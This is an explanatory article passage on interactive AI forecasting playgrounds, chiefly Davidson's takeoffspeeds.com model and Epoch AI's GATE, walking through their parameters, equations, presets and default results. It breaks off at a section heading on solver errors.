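# Interactive Playgrounds for AI Forecasting Models and What They Show About Assumptions

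## What a forecasting playground is and why people build them

A forecasting playground is a web page where readers can change a model's inputs and see how its outputs change. In AI forecasting, these models estimate when AI will be able to do most mental work as well as people, and how fast it will improve around that time. The oldest of the three main playgrounds, takeoffspeeds.com (2023), runs a model that Tom Davidson developed at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The research organisation Epoch AI wrote the code for that site and released its own playground, GATE, in March 2025. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, opened aifuturesmodel.com, which it has revised during 2026.

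Each of these pages has controls with numbers already filled in, and charts that run years or decades into the future. When a visitor changes a number, the curves shift, and so does the date at which AI reaches some milestone. The date may move by a few months or by two decades. Changing one of the 33 inputs to the AI Futures Project's model could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

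### The vocabulary, on a model with three inputs

The terms are easiest to learn on a very small model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, offered one as a companion to the AI Futures Project's main playground. Its output is the date of the Automated Coder (AC), the project's milestone at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AIs. Its three inputs all concern coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up programmers' work: how large the uplift is today, how fast it grows, and how large it will be when AC arrives. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model tracks uplift minus one and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady pace. The waiting time follows:

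months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at AC and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. That quantity must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the three forecasters derive from surveys of Anthropic's employees, it arrives in November 2027.

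Each of those three numbers is a *parameter*, a number the model takes as given. A *default* is the value a parameter has when the page first loads. Defaults matter because many visitors will see their results before any others. With GATE's default values, for example, the simulated world immediately puts 20% of its economic output into AI development. A *preset* is a named, complete set of parameter values that a reader can load at once. The "best guess" preset on takeoffspeeds.com loads Davidson's own values, including 10^36 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) for the computation needed to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms.

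A *structural assumption* is a choice built into a model's equations or scope, so changing the input values can't alter it. In the three-input model, the structural assumption is that uplift doubles at a steady rate. A reader who thinks uplift will grow faster and faster as AC approaches can shorten the doubling time, but that speeds up the whole path, including the near term, and so misrepresents the reader's belief. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced that playground, identifies a larger structural assumption, that every task in the economy becomes automatable once enough computation and innovation accumulate.

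The date of May 2028 is a *conditional forecast*, which states what follows if the chosen inputs and equations are right. The forecaster may not expect it to come true. Epoch AI itself calls GATE's immediate 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, unrealistic. An *all-things-considered forecast* is what a forecaster does expect, after adjusting the model's output for what the model omits. Lifland, for example, moves the model's AC date later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data.

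The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The project settled on that reading only in August 2026. Lifland and colleagues admit that, until then, its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some of the forecasters assumed there would be none.

In a *Monte Carlo run*, a computer runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges, producing a distribution of dates instead of a single date. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes such a run with 10,000 samples. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the same site, gives the result as a median date of 2045 for AGI (artificial general intelligence), which Davidson defines as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human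 professional. That figure is now of historical interest. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all think a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human research team, will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

### The loop inside the models

The three big playgrounds use very different equations, but the same feedback loop drives them all. Investment pays for computing hardware and research. More computation and better algorithms produce AI that can do more kinds of work. Some of that work is AI research, so the next improvement comes sooner than it would with human researchers alone. Other work produces goods and services, and part of the proceeds goes back into AI.

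GATE and Davidson's model simulate the whole feedback loop. In GATE, growth from automation leads to further investment in computing and research. Davidson's model has three production functions (equations that turn labour, capital and computation into output), one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research, and AI can take over tasks in all three. As a result, Davidson (2023) explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, spending accelerates as AGI draws near, which makes hardware and algorithms improve faster. Earlier models had assumed a steady rate of improvement.

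The AI Futures Project's model simulates only part of the feedback loop. AI speeds up software research, and better software makes better AI. But the forecasters supply the growth of computing hardware as a series of numbers, and AI in the model never helps design or manufacture chips. The forecasters correct for this by hand. Lifland shortens the model's takeoff mainly to account for automated hardware research, hardware production and the wider economy.

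All three models measure AI progress, and so how far the loop has gone, in *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company trains a system with ten times as many operations as before, using algorithms that need a tenth as many operations for the same result, effective compute rises a hundredfold. The measure's weakness is that somebody has to choose a test on which two systems count as equal. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes this, and adds that treating training computation as a single number that determines capability looks increasingly doubtful. The project's page now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, instead of effective compute.

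*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of work to far exceeding human ability. Davidson measures its speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means profitably and with less than a year of work to fit the AI in, so the measure concerns what AI could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Davidson's best guess is that the 100% system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% system. Developers would cross that gap in a little under six years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, or in two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. Davidson thinks growth will probably exceed the lower rate and could reach the higher one. The Monte Carlo run gave a median takeoff of 3.6 years, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

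Forecasters at the AI Futures Project measure takeoff from AC to AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, or to superintelligence. A "three-year takeoff" on their page is therefore a different event from a three-year takeoff on Davidson's, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Where the idea came from

Documents with adjustable assumptions are older than AI forecasting. In his essay *Explorable Explanations* (2011), the interface designer Bret Victor proposed the "reactive document", a text whose numbers the reader can change by dragging them. His example was a California ballot measure that would have added $18 to the annual vehicle registration bill to pay for state parks. A reader who wonders why the fee was $18 can change it, along with the share of vehicles that pay it and the price of park admission, and the sentences about the parks'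 budget and attendance update to match.

Victor expected reactive documents to have two benefits. Authors would have to disclose the models behind their arguments, so others could examine and refute faulty ones. Opponents could also each publish a reactive document, letting readers compare models where they now compare slogans. But Victor was scornful of most interactive graphics, which "dump the user in a sandbox" and leave people to work things out alone. Victor thought an explanation needs an author who guides readers and raises questions they can answer using the controls. In a 2024 postscript, Victor complained that people now use the term for almost any article with interactive pictures. Victor had meant a written argument based on models that the reader can edit, where the reader "rebuts by modifying the models."

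An early example comes from climate economics. DICE, by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, is an integrated assessment model, which means it links a physical process to an economy and follows both through time. RDCEP, a research centre on climate and energy policy, put the 2010 version online as *webDICE*, where users choose input parameters and policies for controlling carbon. The centre gave users these choices because the default values "only present the user with one set of projected potential impacts", while people hold different beliefs about the climate, the economy and the future. *Dynamic Integrated Climate Economy (DICE) Modeling* (Penny, Sethi and Smyth, 2017) presents a university teaching unit built around webDICE.

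webDICE also shows that the border between parameters and structural assumptions can move. Its builders let users pick among several damage functions, the equations that convert warming into economic loss. That choice is structural in most models, and in webDICE it is a menu. The AI Futures Project did something similar in August 2026, when it added a dropdown with three methods of estimating how capable an AI must be to count as AC. For anything that the menus leave out, users of webDICE can take the open-source code and rewrite it, though few casual visitors will. The debt to climate modelling is explicit in GATE, whose technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), presents it as an integrated assessment model for AI automation.

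The direct ancestor of the AI playgrounds is a spreadsheet. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) estimated the computation needed to train a "transformative" AI by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs, and then asked when somebody could afford that much. Cotra released a template spreadsheet for the affordability step, along with three completed versions labelled best guess, conservative and aggressive, which effectively served as presets. In the post announcing the work, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra also pointed to a link with the forecasting platform Elicit that let readers see the values other people had given for various parameters. None of the later playgrounds' builders list this among their main features, which is a pity, because it shows readers where opinions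 differ.

The report gave readers good reason to want adjustable inputs. Under the hypotheses to which Cotra gave most weight, the median training requirement ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, a ten-million-fold difference, depending on how long a stretch of thinking each training example requires. Cotra called this the biggest source of uncertainty and asked readers not to share the key graphs on social media, where they would have spread without that context. The headline date, in the 2050s, spread anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that most of the report's disputed assumptions held up but its date was about twenty years too late. Davidson kept Cotra's training requirement, added the feedback loop around it and moved the model from a spreadsheet to a web page.

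### What the builders want, and what sceptics expect

The builders' stated aims are fairly modest. Epoch AI hoped that takeoffspeeds.com would help people understand Davidson's report, develop intuitions about AI development and do further research. Open Philanthropy suggested that non-technical readers watch a video, read a blog post and then play with the model. This is close to what Victor asked for, because readers reach the playground after an author's explanation.

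Earlier playgrounds were meant for teaching, but Epoch AI built GATE to make key assumptions explicit and hoped for "a more transparent debate about the economic impacts of AI". It advised users to treat the outputs as a qualitative description of how AI development might go, not as precise predictions. That advice is hard to follow when the page shows exact curves after every adjustment. The AI Futures Project goes further than Epoch AI, since its members use their model to make dated forecasts, which they publish. They invite anyone who disagrees with their guesses to enter different ones.

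People who build playgrounds hope they will show which beliefs drive a conclusion. Two people whose forecasts differ by fifteen years can change one input at a time until they find the one responsible for the gap, and then argue about that. A model can also reveal that two beliefs conflict. While playing with the takeoffspeeds.com model, Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years without assuming that AGI would have taken at least 10^38 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. In that model, then, it is hard to reconcile expecting a slow takeoff with thinking AGI is fairly easy to build.

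Sceptics, by contrast, can expect the same controls to reinforce readers' existing opinions. A reader who already has a date in mind can back-fit, adjusting dozens of parameters, many of them guesses, until the chart shows that date, and then treat the chart as support for it. Experts can do this too. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters say that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose their parameters. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's output before setting the uplift inputs.

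That precaution suggests a way to tell which of the two expectations is right. Someone who learns from a playground and someone who adjusts it to get the date they want move the sliders in the same way. But the person who learns settles on their inputs before seeing the date, and sometimes changes their mind because of a date they didn't want.

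## How takeoffspeeds.com turns a training requirement into a takeoff

Anyone who wants to settle on inputs before seeing the date has to know what the inputs do. That takes some effort on takeoffspeeds.com, because the Full Takeoff Model behind the page simulates the whole world economy, but the central idea is fairly simple. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) treats takeoff as a distance that AI developers cover at a certain speed. The distance is the gap in effective compute between the 20% system and the 100% system, and the speed is how fast the effective compute of the largest training run grows.

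Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary point from which to measure takeoff. AI could pass a 5% threshold through a single success, such as self-driving cars, and by 50% it may already have transformed the economy. Automating 20% of cognitive work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion and about half of that pays for human labour.

### From a training requirement to a number of years

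The calculation starts from the *training requirement* for AGI, which the "best guess" preset puts at 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. (The site's *Monte Carlo analysis* gives the same figure for 2022 algorithms. At the rate of software progress that Davidson assumes, those two years are worth less than a factor of two.)

The second input is the *FLOP gap*, the ratio of AGI's training requirement to the 20% system's. With the best guess of 10^4, the 20% system requires 10^32 FLOP to train. The model uses a curve to assign a share of tasks to each amount of effective compute between the two requirements.

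To find out when developers reach 10^32 and 10^36, the model breaks effective compute into three parts:

E = S × H × D

E is the effective compute of the largest training run. S is software efficiency, meaning how many operations with 2020 algorithms one operation is worth with current ones. H is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and D is the number of dollars that the developer spends on the run. Since the three parts multiply, their growth rates add:

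g(E) = g(S) + g(H) + g(D)

Here g stands for a continuous growth rate, so a quantity with g = 0.3 grows by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35, in a year. The time to cross the gap is then

years = ln(FLOP gap) ÷ g(E)

where ln is the natural logarithm and g(E) is the average rate during the crossing. Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* has a worked example with a millionfold gap. If spending grows at 30%, hardware at 40% and software at 40%, g(E) is 1.1. The logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the crossing takes about 12.6 years.

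For the real forecast, Davidson expects growth to depend on "wake-up", the moment when companies and governments grasp how much money and power advanced AI could bring. By default, this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. Worldwide spending on AI computing then doubles about every three years. The *Takeoff speeds report* supports this rate with indirect evidence: the revenue growth of the chipmaker TSMC, the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory, and the growth of munitions output in the Second World War.

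Developers can also devote a larger fraction of the world's AI chips to a single training run. This fraction can double or triple each year until it reaches a ceiling of about 10%, so it speeds up growth only briefly. If the FLOP gap is a factor of 100, this period of faster growth covers half of the distance, and crossing the whole gap takes two or three years. With the best-guess gap of 10,000, most of the crossing happens after the fraction reaches its ceiling, when effective compute grows by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Davidson gets a takeoff of about eight years this way.

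### What automation adds

That eight-year figure excludes the feedback loop, as if companies built ever better AI but used it only for demonstrations. In the full model, companies also put the AI to work.

The model moves forward in small time steps. At each step, it computes E and uses it to find the share of tasks that AI can perform. It also checks whether there are enough chips to run the AI in place of the people who do those tasks now. Then it divides labour, capital and computation among ordinary production, hardware research and software research. The results determine how efficient hardware and software are, and how large the economy is, at the next step. Population is one of the few things that AI can't affect, because labour grows along a path fixed in advance, as the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains.

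Research turns into progress through a simple rule, here written for software:

S ∝ R^r, and therefore g(S) = r × g(R)

R is all the research input accumulated so far, and r is the *returns* to research, the number of times that efficiency doubles when R doubles. The best-guess r for software is 1.25. In Davidson's model, human effort alone increases R by about 25% a year after wake-up, so software improves at about 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years. Hardware follows the same rule. Its r is much higher, at about 5, but its R has been growing at only about 5% a year.

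The effect of AI on production and research comes from a standard tool of growth economics, the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function. In a stripped-down version without machinery, it looks like this:

Y = [(y₁^ρ + y₂^ρ + … + yₙ^ρ) ÷ n]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, n is the number of tasks and y₁ to yₙ are the amounts of work that go into each task. The parameter ρ (rho) controls how well more work on one task makes up for less on another. When ρ is 1, the tasks are perfect substitutes. When ρ is negative, a shortage of work on any one task limits total output, however much work goes into the others. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5.

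Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks. The people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human work. If AI merely keeps pace on its own tasks, output rises by that same factor. If AI's output is unlimited, the automated tasks drop out of the sum altogether, because a huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero. Only the human tasks then limit output, and the gain reaches its maximum:

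1/(1 − x) ≤ gain in output ≤ [1/(1 − x)]^(1 − 1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.5, the exponent is 3, so automating half of all tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64. The same formula gives the boost to the year's research effort. The acceleration comes from this boost, because more research raises E, which automates more tasks.

The full model produces smaller gains from AI because it reserves some tasks for machinery and equipment. Davidson makes a "wild guess" that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would raise world output about 6-fold and hardware research about 100-fold. In software research, the equipment is the chips that researchers need for experiments.

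The full model has more bottlenecks than the simple calculation, which lengthens takeoff to about 12 years with human investment alone. Adding the automation loop shortens it to about five.

### The three most discussed inputs

The training requirement comes almost directly from Cotra's biological anchors, where the median for transformative AI was 10^35 FLOP. The *Takeoff speeds report* adds one order of magnitude because AGI is probably harder to build than transformative AI. No experiment supports the resulting 10^36 FLOP. It is about 300 billion times the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train Google's language model PaLM, which the report takes to be the largest known training run in mid-2022.

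For the FLOP gap, the *Takeoff speeds report* collects eight considerations and gives each a weight from 1 to 5.

| Consideration | Gap it suggests, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for AGI | A low requirement leaves room only for a small gap | 5 |
| Abilities of AI in 2022 | The 20% system is still well ahead, which also limits the gap | 3 |
| Some tasks need much longer thinking per training example | More than 5 | 2 |
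| AI finds some domains much easier than others | About 5, perhaps 8 | 4 |
| Progress with scale within one domain | About 5 | 3 |
| Animal brains of different sizes | About 3 | 2 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Jobs are hard to automate in part | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The brain-size argument shows how rough this evidence is. Studies of people suggest that a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size amounts to 24 such steps, or about 110 points, the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155. That seems enough to go from doing less than 20% of economic tasks to doing all of them. An AI model ten times larger needs about 100 times as much training computation, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude.

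One objection is that AI's abilities are much more uneven than a person's. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do. AI could therefore take over its easiest 20% of tasks long before it could manage the hardest, which is a reason to assume a wider gap. Davidson accepts the objection and settles on four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

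Visitors may not expect that widening the gap, with the training requirement held at 10^36, makes takeoff slower but brings AGI *sooner*. A wider gap means that useful AI arrives earlier, so it has longer to speed up the research that leads to AGI.

Of the three estimates, the one for returns to software research has the weakest data. Davidson compares how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research spending has grown. Most measurements in particular domains show efficiency doubling every one to two years, but Davidson follows Cotra in assuming a doubling time of 2.5 years for the algorithms that would train AGI, and calls this conservative. This assumption gives a value of 1.25 when combined with an estimate of past spending that Davidson concedes is shaky. Halving the doubling time would double the parameter to 2.5, the value Kokotajlo preferred when resetting the model's inputs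 in 2023.

Once AI does all the software research, the amount of research grows in step with software efficiency, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Without other bottlenecks, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. The model's r of 1.25 is slightly above 1, so progress accelerates, though a shortage of chips for experiments could cancel the effect. Davidson thinks runaway software progress is more likely than not at that point, and expects superintelligence less than a year after AGI.

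### What the site offers

In the playground on takeoffspeeds.com, visitors enter values and get charts of the main variables and tables of results. Each parameter comes with an explanation, a justification and three values, labelled conservative, best guess and aggressive. For example, the three values for the delay between designing a chip and selling it are two and a half years, one year and no delay. The "best guess" preset loads the middle value for every parameter. "Aggressive" means faster takeoff, but not necessarily earlier AGI, as the FLOP gap shows.

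A second part has four ready-made reports, and a third has a clickable diagram of the equations. Epoch AI considers the Monte Carlo report especially important because it summarises the scenarios that are most plausible under the model. According to Davidson, a parameter's value falls between conservative and best guess in half of the report's 10,000 draws, and between best guess and aggressive in the other half, which would rule out anything beyond the conservative and aggressive values. But the notes to the published code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, describe these outer values as the 5th and 95th percentiles, in which case a tenth of the draws would lie beyond them. The difference would affect the most extreme forecasts.

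The inputs are also correlated. A draw with fast growth in software spending usually has fast growth in hardware spending too, and a high training requirement tends to come with a wide FLOP gap. Davidson suspects these correlations are too strong, which would make extreme outcomes look more likely than they are. The program also redraws the other inputs whenever a set implies that existing AI could automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This lowers the median FLOP gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

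The "aggressive" Monte Carlo report changes one thing, the distribution of training requirements, whose median falls from about 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP. Davidson ran it because some people found the original figure too high. These were the results in 2023:

| | Main run | Aggressive run |
|---|---|---|
| Year of full automation, 10th percentile | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| Year of full automation, median | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
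| Year of full automation, 90th percentile | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |
| Takeoff in years, 10th percentile | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Takeoff in years, median | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Takeoff in years, 90th percentile | 12.5 | 6.1 |

"Full automation" here means that AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, and the takeoff figures cover only the simulations where this happens before 2100. The *Monte Carlo analysis* reports that this happened in 89% of simulations in the main run. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly higher medians, 2045 and 3.6 years, presumably from an earlier version of the run.

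The median takeoff of 2.9 years is also well below the best-guess preset's five years. Part of the difference comes from the filter, since a narrower gap takes less time to cross. The rest comes from draws in which AI research is much easier to automate than the wider economy, so AI is already doing much of the research by the time the takeoff period starts.

Davidson's all-things-considered forecast kept a median of about three years but was more spread out, with a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of one longer than 20 years. The short end allows for sudden jumps in ability, which the model's smooth curve excludes. The long end allows for delays in putting AI to use and for the work of gathering training data.

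The third report ranks the inputs by importance. For each parameter, the program runs the model with the conservative value and again with the aggressive one, leaves everything else at best guess, and measures how much the length of takeoff changes. Davidson draws this order from the results:

1. The training requirement for AGI.
2. The FLOP gap.
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel, which determines how much faster progress gets when the number of researchers doubles.
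4. Returns to software research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How badly the tasks that AI can't yet do hold up research.
7. How far developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting the AI think for longer.

Epoch AI itself calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis". The ranking depends on the width of each input's range, and the top two inputs' ranges span many orders of magnitude, so the ranking partly reflects how unsure Davidson was about each input.

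The last report compares nine scenarios, which combine conservative, best-guess and aggressive inputs with short, medium and long timelines to AGI. Each timeline has its own training requirement and FLOP gap, according to Epoch AI's code notes. This lets a reader compare fast and slow takeoffs without also changing the difficulty of AGI. Davidson gives a simpler comparison in which the difficulty does change. Full automation comes in 2038 with a training requirement of about 10^33 FLOP and a gap of three orders of magnitude, in 2044 with 10^36 FLOP and a gap of four, and in 2050 with 10^39 FLOP and a gap of six. A millionfold increase in the requirement delays full automation by only 12 years because the wider gap gives AI longer to help with the research.

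### How the defaults aged

These dates are now outdated. When the AI Futures Project launched its own model in December 2025, its forecasters wrote that Davidson's original settings had put AGI in 2040, and that newer data moved the same model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The 2040 figure probably includes the option of longer thinking, because Davidson's best guess without it was 2044 and Davidson estimated that it shortens timelines by about five years.

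The growth rates are the most outdated settings. Effective compute originally grew about 2.5-fold a year in the model. Epoch AI later measured training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms becoming about three times as efficient each year, which together imply roughly twelvefold growth. Changing only the growth rates, even to cautious versions of these estimates, moves full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

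The default training requirement is also out of date, although nobody can measure the true requirement directly. Suppose the best systems of 2024, trained with about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's curve from partial to full automation then implies a requirement of about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude below the default of 10^36. With both changes, the model gives late 2028. The 2.5% is a guess, but it is about systems people can try out, whereas the default came from comparisons with brains and evolution. The resulting requirement is also much closer to the median in the "aggressive" report than to Davidson's best guess.

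Some facts about 2023 are built into the model less visibly. For example, the Monte Carlo filter discards any set of inputs under which AI could already automate more than 5% of AI research. This check was sensible when Davidson wrote it, but as AI improves, the filter starts to reject inputs that fit the evidence.

The page is hard to update because visitors don't enter the quantities that researchers measure. For example, they can't enter a twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute. The model calculates that rate from the returns to research, the growth of spending and the timing of wake-up, and many combinations of these would produce the same rate. Two visitors could both match the new data, one by raising software returns and the other by raising the growth of spending, and still get different takeoffs, because returns still matter after AI has replaced the human researchers.

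## How Epoch's GATE playground simulates an economy, and when its output is a solver error

Visitors to takeoffspeeds.com set how fast AI spending grows once companies and governments recognise AI's importance. GATE instead calculates how much the world should invest in AI each year, given the visitor's other inputs, which is why "endogenous" appears in its full name, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. To do this, the program has to solve a large optimisation problem every time someone changes an input, and it doesn't always find the right solution.

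### From investment to automated work

GATE has three modules. The first turns money into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the third turns automated tasks into economic output, part of which pays for more AI. In the technical paper, *GATE*, the first module starts from a simple product:

C = Q × S

C is the world's stock of effective compute, Q is the number of operations the world's AI chips can perform in a year, and S is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025. Spending on chips, hardware research or software research can raise C. Better software improves all chips immediately, but better hardware improves only chips bought afterwards.

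Software efficiency grows at the rate

g(S) = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ × Λ

where I is yearly spending on software research. The exponent λ is below 1, so doubling the spending less than doubles the rate of progress. Because φ is above zero, progress gets harder as software improves. The constant θ fits the equation to recent growth. Λ starts at 1 and falls to 0 as S approaches a maximum, by default 10,000 times the efficiency of 2025. It falls with the logarithm of S, so once software is 100 times better than in 2025, the limit alone has halved the rate of progress. Hardware research follows the same rule with different numbers.

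With GATE's default settings, buying chips at a rate of half the existing stock per year costs 3.75 times as much as buying them slowly, and buying them at a rate of the whole stock per year costs ten times as much. Epoch AI made this penalty for speed much steeper than the one for ordinary capital because chipmaking depends on specialised machines and materials.

The second module has a curve like the one in Davidson's model. Between a threshold C₀ and the training requirement T, the share of tasks that AI can do is

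f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C_T − log C₀) ÷ (log T − log C₀)

Here f₀ is the share of tasks that AI can do at the start, 10% by default, and C_T is the effective compute of the largest training run, with an allowance for letting the AI think longer. Below C₀ the share stays at 10%, and at T it reaches 100%. The default T is 10^36.5 FLOP, which Epoch AI took from Cotra's biological anchors, and the default C₀ works out to about 10^30.5 FLOP. Between C₀ and T, every tenfold increase in effective compute automates roughly another 15% of tasks.

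At its default maximum, longer thinking is equivalent to a training run about 300 times larger, so a run of 10^34 FLOP is enough to make full automation possible. But a system with only a tenth of the training that a task requires needs 100 times as much computation to do the task.

AI systems at work count as "digital workers". The number of digital workers on each task is the computation assigned to it divided by the computation needed to match one human worker. By default, matching one worker takes 10^15 FLOP a year on the easiest tasks, a figure that comes from early software for reading printed characters, and 10^24 FLOP a year on the hardest, somewhat above an estimate for the human brain.

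In the third module, people and digital workers produce output together:

Y = A × W^(1−α) × K^α

Y is world output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and α is 0.35. W combines the work done on all tasks, using the same CES formula as Davidson's model, with ρ at −0.65. A is the general level of technology, and GATE keeps it constant, so AI in the model never speeds up research outside AI itself. (Visitors can add a fixed factor such as land, which the defaults leave out.)

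### The planner

An imaginary "social planner" makes the investment decisions. The planner's aim is to make the following sum as large as possible:

V = Σ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

The sum runs over all years t, c is consumption per person, and n is population growth. The discount rate β, 5% by default, makes later consumption count for less. The parameter η, 1.45 by default, controls how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

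Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides computation between training AI and running it. Spending more on AI now reduces consumption at first but greatly increases it later.

GATE's planner also knows from the first day how much effective compute full automation will require and what that automation will be worth, whereas the investors in Davidson's model must first recognize AI's potential. Investment in GATE therefore surges before AI has earned much.

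### The controls

At its release, the playground had more than forty parameters in three categories. These are some of the important ones, with the ranges and defaults from the technical paper:

| Category | Parameter | Range | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and compute | Training requirement for full automation, T | 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP | 10^36.5 FLOP |
| AI and compute | FLOP gap fraction | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.55 |
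| AI and compute | Steepness of the penalty for buying chips fast | 3 to 5 | 4 |
| Technology and research | Maximum software efficiency | 50 to 10^8 | 10^4 |
| General economics | Substitution between tasks, ρ | −5 to −0.2 | −0.65 |
| General economics | Discount rate, β | 3% to 7% | 5% |
| General economics | Falling value of extra consumption, η | 1 to 6 | 1.45 |

The FLOP gap fraction sets C₀. It is the FLOP gap as a share of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the largest training run of early 2025 and T. Raising T therefore also widens the gap, unless the visitor lowers the fraction. Epoch AI's current documentation lists the training requirement, this fraction and the returns to hardware and software research as the most important inputs. These are nearly the same inputs that Davidson ranked highest.

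Visitors could also load presets with median, 5th-percentile or 95th-percentile values. A comparison mode let them save several runs and view the charts side by side.

Three add-ons, all off by default, make the simulated economy less idealized. The first, investor uncertainty, has the planner assign probabilities to different limits on how much work AI will ever be able to do, such as a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks. This uncertainty affects only investment, because automation in the simulation always continues to the highest limit the planner considers.

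By default, workers whose tasks AI takes over move at once to the remaining tasks. The labour reallocation add-on stops them from moving at all. The third add-on, the "R&D wedge", accounts for research externalities, the benefits of a company's research that go to others. Companies tend to invest too little in research because of these externalities, so the wedge divides research spending by a number the visitor chooses.

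### What the default run shows

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives the fullest account of GATE's default results. The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. That is roughly 80 times actual spending on chips and AI research, which is about $305 billion a year in GATE's starting values.

The world economy then grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive growth", when AI does somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected explosive growth, but not so long before full automation.

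A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Assuming unlimited digital workers and no new capital, automating a share x of tasks can multiply output by at most [1/(1 − x)]^1.65 under the default ρ and α. Moving from 10% to 30% automation raises that ceiling by about half, which works out to growth of about 23% a year if the move takes two years. Because of the two assumptions, the exact match with GATE's figure is partly luck. The calculation still shows that even fairly strong bottlenecks between tasks allow very fast growth if automation is quick, and the planner spends heavily to make it quick.

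Epoch AI's announcement, *GATE*, gives no single year for full automation. Epoch AI reported that even with modest returns to research, the world can assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. It put economic growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year.

The add-ons lower these numbers less than their builders expected. Potlogea and Ho found that an R&D wedge of 10 hardly changes investment in 2025. Adding investor uncertainty, with a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks, lowers that investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three add-ons on, growth is 12% a year when AI does 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their 20th-century peak. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

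Potlogea and Ho consider growth of 23% in 2027 extremely unlikely, though the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* treated it as GATE's headline claim. They are less sure why actual investment is so far below the planner's $25 trillion. The possible reasons they give include fear of future regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and conformism among investors. They also say GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They conclude that the world may well be investing too little in AI, at least before counting the harm AI could do. That conclusion seems to rely too heavily on a planner who knows in advance that full automation is possible and what it requires, which real investors don't know.

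### When a strange curve is a mistake

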